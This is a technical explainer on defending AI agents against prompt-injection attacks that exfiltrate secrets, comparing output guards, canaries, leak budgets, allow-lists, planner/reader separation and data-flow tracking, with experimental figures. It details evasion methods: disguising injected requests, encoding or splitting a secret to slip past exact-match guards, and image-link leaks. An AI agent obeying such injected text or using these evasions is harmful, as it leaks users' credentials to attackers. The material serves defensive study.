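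A developer can run the same comparison and report attack success by number of attempts, since a single recall figure doesn't show how quickly protection declines as the attacker retries. Slowing the attacker helps if each attempt has to go through the live system, where failed pages trigger alarms that the operator can investigate. An attacker who can rehearse on a private copy of the agent and detector may succeed with the first page the live system reads.

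## Testing the output check against encoded and split data

Rewording a page can get an attack past the detector that scans the page, but not past the check on outgoing calls, because rewording doesn't change the secret the agent sends. To try to evade that check, the attacker can tell the agent to encode the secret or send it in pieces.

### Secrets that change form

A search for the exact secret misses an encoded copy, because encoding represents the same information with different characters. Decoding first helps only if the software can identify the encoding the agent used.

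Rahman and Kim tested the output check on gpt-4o, using the integrity-check disguise from their rewording experiments. The page contained a request for the secret, either unchanged or in one of five altered forms, and they ran 20 trials of each. The check blocked calls to untrusted addresses if it found the secret in them. Its first version searched for the exact secret, while the second undid a set of known alterations before searching. The researchers then tried three forms that the second version was not written to handle.

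| Form of the secret | No guard | Exact match | Match after decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Five altered forms that the second guard could undo | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| All six of these | 56.7% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Three forms that it could not undo | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Exact matching stopped the eight leaks of the unchanged secret and none of the other 60. The second guard's 0% result is weak evidence, because the researchers wrote the guard to undo the same forms they tested it on. The guard made no difference on the three new forms.

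The 33.3% is an average across three forms. One leaked in all 20 trials, and the other two never leaked, even without a guard. An attacker would use the form that works, so the guard's real failure rate here is 100%.

The agent has to do the encoding, so the attacker can only use forms the agent is able to produce. When the researchers asked gpt-4o directly to encode the secret in six ways, it always succeeded with five and never with the sixth. One of the two forms that never leaked was among those five, so a differently worded page might have gotten the agent to leak the secret in that form.

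The researchers scored these trials with a separate program that could decode every form in the test. Without one, a test would count any encoded leak the guard missed as a safe call. Developers should also hold back some encodings when developing the guard, and report the worst result as well as the average.

The judge that had flagged every disguised page also flagged the pages with requests for the secret in the three new forms, in all 30 checks. Only the outgoing value looked different, and the pages still contained a request to send out a secret. An attacker would therefore have to disguise both the request and the secret to get past both checks.

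Even a guard that could undo every encoding would miss some leaks. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) found that a trained program can sometimes infer a secret from a model's ordinary replies, even when the replies contain no recognisable form of it.

### Secrets sent in pieces

Suppose a guard blocks any call that contains at least eight consecutive characters of a 20-character key. An agent that sends the key in five pieces of four characters never triggers it. Lowering the limit to four would catch the pieces but could also flag ordinary text, especially if the secret is a password made of common words.

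When Lan and colleagues had the injected page tell the agent to split the secret into four parts, the share of runs whose first request contained recognisable private data fell from 96.7% to 26.3%. Splitting also made the attack less reliable, because the agent had to keep track of the parts over several calls. At least one request reached the attacker's server in 77% of runs with splitting and 99% of runs without it.

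These figures don't show how often the attacker received the whole secret. Lan and colleagues define a completion rate but do not report it. Their measure of visible leakage is also doubtful. The share of runs with private data in the first three requests can't be lower than the share with private data in the first request, yet the 15.8% they report for the first three is lower.

The simplest way for a guard to deal with splitting is to record which characters of each known secret have already left the system and add them up. With a limit of eight characters, the guard in the example would let out the first piece and block the second, which would bring the total to eight. It should keep one total for each secret, not for each destination, because an attacker may use several addresses. The total should also carry over between sessions, or the attacker could start again from zero.

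This method works only if the software recognises the pieces. If the agent encodes the key before splitting it, the guard needs another way to estimate how much each message reveals.

### A prototype that keeps a running total

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) describes a prototype that makes such estimates and combines them with canaries and a check on the model's internal state.

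The canaries imitate the format of real credentials and sit in the same context. If an attacker can't tell them apart and takes one credential at random, the chance of an alarm is:

*P* = *k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*)

Here *m* is the number of real credentials, *k* the number of canaries and *β* the share of leaked canaries that the detector misses. With two real keys, eight canaries and a 1% miss rate, the chance that a key leaked at random is a canary and is detected is 0.8 × 0.99, or about 79%. The canaries stop helping if something in the context, such as a label, shows which key works.

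The second check runs after the model has read the page and the request but before it writes anything. It measures how far the model's internal state is from its usual state on 500 harmless prompts. A large difference suggests that the model is about to reveal a credential, and encoding the credential afterwards doesn't hide this difference.

On one small open model, this check reached an AUROC of 0.998 with a false positive rate of 1.5%, compared with 0.73 and 8% for an exact-match search. Chauhan and Revankar warn that these are laboratory results, obtained with credentials in known positions. The check also requires access to the model's internals, which many commercial services do not provide. On a broader test of single attacks, the full prototype detected 94%, compared with 71% without this check.

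The running total is meant for slow leaks. For each reply, a trained model compares how well the reply fits the real secret with how well it fits 16 alternatives, and converts the result into an estimated number of bits. The strongest possible result is that the real secret stands out completely from the other 16, so one reply can add at most:

log₂ 17 ≈ 4.09 bits

The prototype removes suspicious text when the total reaches 90% of a set budget and blocks the reply at 100%. With the 10-bit budget used in the main test, two replies can add at most 8.2 bits, so this check can't act before the third. One of the other two checks has to catch a secret that leaks all at once.

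The score is only a rough guide to how much has leaked. Each character in a random key of letters and digits carries about six bits, so 10 bits would be less than two characters if the estimate were exact. Chauhan and Revankar say the method may underestimate leaks and does not guarantee a limit.

The test of the total used 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight attempts to leak a small part of the secret.

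| Check | Conversations detected |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0% |
| Canaries | 6% |
| Llama Guard, a safety classifier, applied to each turn | 12% |
| Running total | 90% |

The total detected the attack in 45 of the 50 conversations, so the true detection rate could plausibly be from 79% to 96%. On average, it raised the alarm at turn nine. It did not block anything wrongly, but every conversation in the test contained an attack, so the result is little evidence of how often it would wrongly block long harmless sessions. If harmless replies scored 0.1 bits on average, 100 of them would use up the budget.

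In the five missed conversations, the leaks came early and each session ended before its total reached the limit. Early leaks may be common. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), a study of leaks between cooperating agents, recorded 311 cases in which an agent disclosed a protected value for the first time. Of these, 188 (60.5%) happened between the first and third turns. The researchers scripted the type of each turn, and most disclosures followed requests for confirmation, so the timing could differ in real use.

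The prototype checks only the agent's written replies, which is its largest gap. In the developer's case, the token leaves in a field of a tool call, which the prototype would not inspect. Chauhan and Revankar recommend applying the canary check and the running total to tool calls before the calls run.

### Allow-lists and separation

Some checks do not depend on detecting the secret. One is a destination allow-list, a fixed list of addresses to which the agent may send data. If the attacker's address is not on the list, the gate blocks the call whether it contains the whole token, an encoded copy or one piece of it.

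Another option is to keep the secret away from the component that reads outside text. Rahman and Kim built a simplified version of CaMeL, a published design of this kind, by giving a model two roles. The planner has the secret and makes the tool calls, but it is never given the page. The reader summarises the page without access to the secret. An injected instruction can distort the summary, but it can't reach the planner.

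The researchers compared these two defences with SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to ignore instructions in untrusted text. SecAlign receives the page through a separate input channel, and they also tested this kind of channel without the fine-tuning. The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B agents, with 80 trials of the disguised requests and 30 of the new encodings.

| Defence | Disguised requests | New encodings |
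|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 0% |
| Separate channel only | 38.8% | 6.7% |
| SecAlign | 32.5% | 16.7% |
| Destination allow-list | 0% | 0% |
| Separate planner and reader | 0% | 0% |

SecAlign was working correctly. When a page used a stock override phrase to try to make the model print a set message, the ordinary model obeyed in all 20 trials and SecAlign in none. It probably missed the disguised requests because, as with gpt-4o, they looked like part of the user's task. Lan and colleagues also found that labelling outside text as untrusted gave no protection. Their agent still sent data to the attacker in all 30 runs after they wrapped the page in tags labelling it as text the model should not treat as instructions.

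The separate channel appears to have made the agent more vulnerable to disguised requests, but Rahman and Kim treat the differences among the first three rows as noise. They base this on two identical gpt-4o runs that they say differed by about 13 percentage points. Those runs gave 31.9% and 40.0%, so they differed by 13 leaks, or about eight percentage points. The channel may therefore have done some harm, although a test with eight pages is too small to confirm this.

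### Zeros by design and their cost

The allow-list's zeros follow from how the researchers defined a leak. They counted a leak whenever the secret went to any address but the trusted one, and the allow-list blocks all calls to other addresses. More trials could reveal a programming error but could not otherwise change the result. The same is true of the exact-match guard's 0% on unchanged secrets.

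Separating the planner from the reader also largely guarantees the zeros for that design, since the reader can't leak a secret it doesn't have. The planner could still make a mistake, and Rahman and Kim are inconsistent about whether it did. They report no leaks in 100 trials of the overt attacks in one place and one leak in another.

The security result is largely fixed in advance, so it is more useful to measure how much the defence interferes with the agent's work. The researchers report that the agent with a separate planner and reader kept 90% of its usefulness, meaning that its summary named the page's main subjects in nine of ten runs on clean pages. With only ten runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 60% to 98%.

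Summarising is also an easy task for this design, because the planner can decide what to do before the reader opens the page. But if the developer asks the agent to install a library by following its guide, the planner can't choose the steps without knowing what the guide says. Once it knows, the page's author can influence its actions again. Rahman and Kim note that in CaMeL's own evaluation, losses were much larger on tasks that depend on what the agent reads.

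An allow-list limits an agent more when the agent needs to reach more destinations. An agent that files tickets in one company system loses almost no functionality, while one that compares suppliers or books travel must contact sites that nobody could list in advance. Rahman and Kim did not measure how often real agents can work with an allow-list.

An approved address can also be unsafe. Lan and colleagues' allow-list blocked all 30 attempts to reach an attacker's site, but that site was clearly outside the four approved domains. They warn that a real attacker could use a compromised legitimate site, or a trusted one that redirects requests elsewhere. The attacker may also be able to read what the agent posts on an approved site, as in Microsoft's example of an application that can write to public GitHub repositories.

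If the developer's allow-list approved the whole code-hosting site, the agent could put the token in a public comment there. The entry should instead name the company's repository and allow the token only for logging in. Different secrets need different lists, because a destination that should receive one credential usually doesn't need another.

### Tracking where data came from

When destinations have to stay open, the software can track the data instead. It labels the token as secret on entry and gives the same label to anything made from it. The gate can then stop a labelled value from leaving, even if it is an encoded fragment that looks harmless.

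Software can follow each copy and calculation in an ordinary program, but a language model provides no such record. Once the model has read both a token and a web page, any part of its output might depend on either. A system could label everything the model writes afterwards as secret, which is safe but would block many harmless calls, or label only what seems to come from the token, which requires a judgement that can be wrong.

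*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, describes several systems that address this problem. FIDES, a research system from Microsoft, labels data by how secret and how trustworthy it is, and enforces the labels while the agent runs. NeuroTaint, presented in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), examines the record after the run to find out whether outside data influenced an action, so it can't stop a leak. On a benchmark of 400 scenarios that its own developers created, NeuroTaint reached an F1 score of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES.

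Agent-Sentry, described in a 2026 paper of the same name, instructs the agent to state where each value in a tool call came from. This makes Agent-Sentry easy to add to an existing agent, but a hijacked agent might give a false source.

Dai, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SafeFlow*, apply data tracking to groups of agents that divide a task among themselves. Their system uses seven labels:

| Role | Labels |
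|---|---|
| Protected source | Sensitive read, credential access |
| Risky action | External send, privileged execution, code execution, destructive write |
| Attempt to control the system | Prompt override |

In the paper's worked example, the request is to read a configuration file, extract a token and email it to an outside address. One agent reads the file, a second rewrites the contents and a third prepares the email. Each step might look acceptable on its own. SafeFlow copies the credential label from step to step and holds the email until it has checked the whole path. It then blocks the email because sending it would pass a credential to an outside address without authorisation.

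SafeFlow releases a held action only if the task requires it, the target is authorised and no blocking rule applies. A language model helps assign the labels, but its explanations can't remove a label, and fixed rules determine the final decision.

Dai and colleagues tested SafeFlow on 440 harmful tasks from four benchmarks. It cut the attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%, while the best of three other defences cut it to 27.5%. When attackers split a harmful task among several agents, the rate was 20.9% with SafeFlow and 88.0% without any defence. Passing labels between agents mattered, since the rate rose from 12.7% to 22.8% when only three of the seven labels could be passed.

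The benchmarks also include risky code and other harmful actions, so these rates are not specific to exfiltration. In a smaller, more relevant audit of harmful cases where every step looked acceptable by itself, SafeFlow blocked 28 of the 32 cases that involved stealing credentials.

The system wrongly flagged between 4.6% and 7.2% of harmless tasks, depending on the benchmark. It completed about 91% of them, compared with 95% without a defence. On harmful tasks, it added an average of 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds.

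SafeFlow can miss a leak if the log does not connect the step that read the secret to the step that sent it, or if the secret was never labelled. It can also block a legitimate message if the record of the user's authorisation is missing. The model that helps with the labels reads untrusted text, so an attacker can try to mislead it. False claims of authorisation in retrieved text raised the attack success rate from 12.7% to 15.4%.

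### What companies do about links

Large AI companies already use some checks of this kind against leaks through links and images. According to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), Gemini does not display images from external addresses. This closes the route used in EchoLeak, whatever the address contains. Gemini also removes links that Google's Safe Browsing service flags as suspicious and asks the user to confirm some risky actions. The link check is weaker than the image rule because it has to recognise a bad address, and an attacker may use a newly registered one.

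Microsoft makes a similar distinction between deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail, and probabilistic ones, which only make it less likely to succeed. After a security researcher reported a leak through Markdown images, the company blocked that route deterministically, and it has done the same for certain untrusted links. Where it can't sufficiently detect or prevent harm, it relies on the user's consent. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to send it.

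According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), an agent can load an address automatically if a separate web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. An address containing the developer's token would normally fail this test. OpenAI does not rely on a list of trusted sites because a trusted site may redirect the agent to another site, and a strict list would produce so many warnings that users might learn to click through them.

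When an address fails the check, the agent has to try another site or the user gets a warning. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the warning can show what information the agent would send. This is more useful than a general request for permission because the developer could see the token in the address.

The rule leaves a small gap, since the choice between two public pages could reveal one bit to someone who can see which page the agent loads. OpenAI also says a public address does not make a page's content trustworthy. None of the three companies gives error rates for these link defences, so outsiders can't tell how often they miss a leak or interrupt harmless work.

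### Which checks should decide

A check's result should be final only when it is reliable enough to act on without other evidence. For many checks, only one of the possible results is that reliable. Finding the developer's token in a call to an unknown address is a good reason to block the call, but the agent may have encoded the token, so not finding it isn't enough reason to allow the call.

| Check | What it can decide | What it should only inform |
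|---|---|---|
| Destination rule | Block a credential from going anywhere not approved for it | Whether other private data may go to an approved address |
| Search for known secrets and canaries | Block a match on its way to an unapproved address | Whether a call without a match is safe |
| Running total | Block further sending once known pieces add up to a set limit | How much has leaked, if the total is only an estimate |
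| Data tracking | Hold a call when the log links a private source to an outside address | Whether a value is harmless, if a model supplied the labels |
| Image and link rules | Stop the automatic loading of unverified addresses | Whether the content of a verified page is honest |
| Wording, layout and entropy | Nothing without other evidence | How closely to examine later actions |

Agent-Sentry divides the work similarly. Its first stage uses the recorded sources of the values to allow or block the clear cases, and a language model judges only the rest. This limits how many decisions an attacker can influence by misleading the model.

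A high wording score can still be useful if it changes what the agent may do next. In the developer's case, the gate could respond to the hidden paragraph by limiting the agent to approved destinations for the rest of the task. The agent could still finish the summary, and if the score was a false alarm, the developer could approve any other destination the agent needed.
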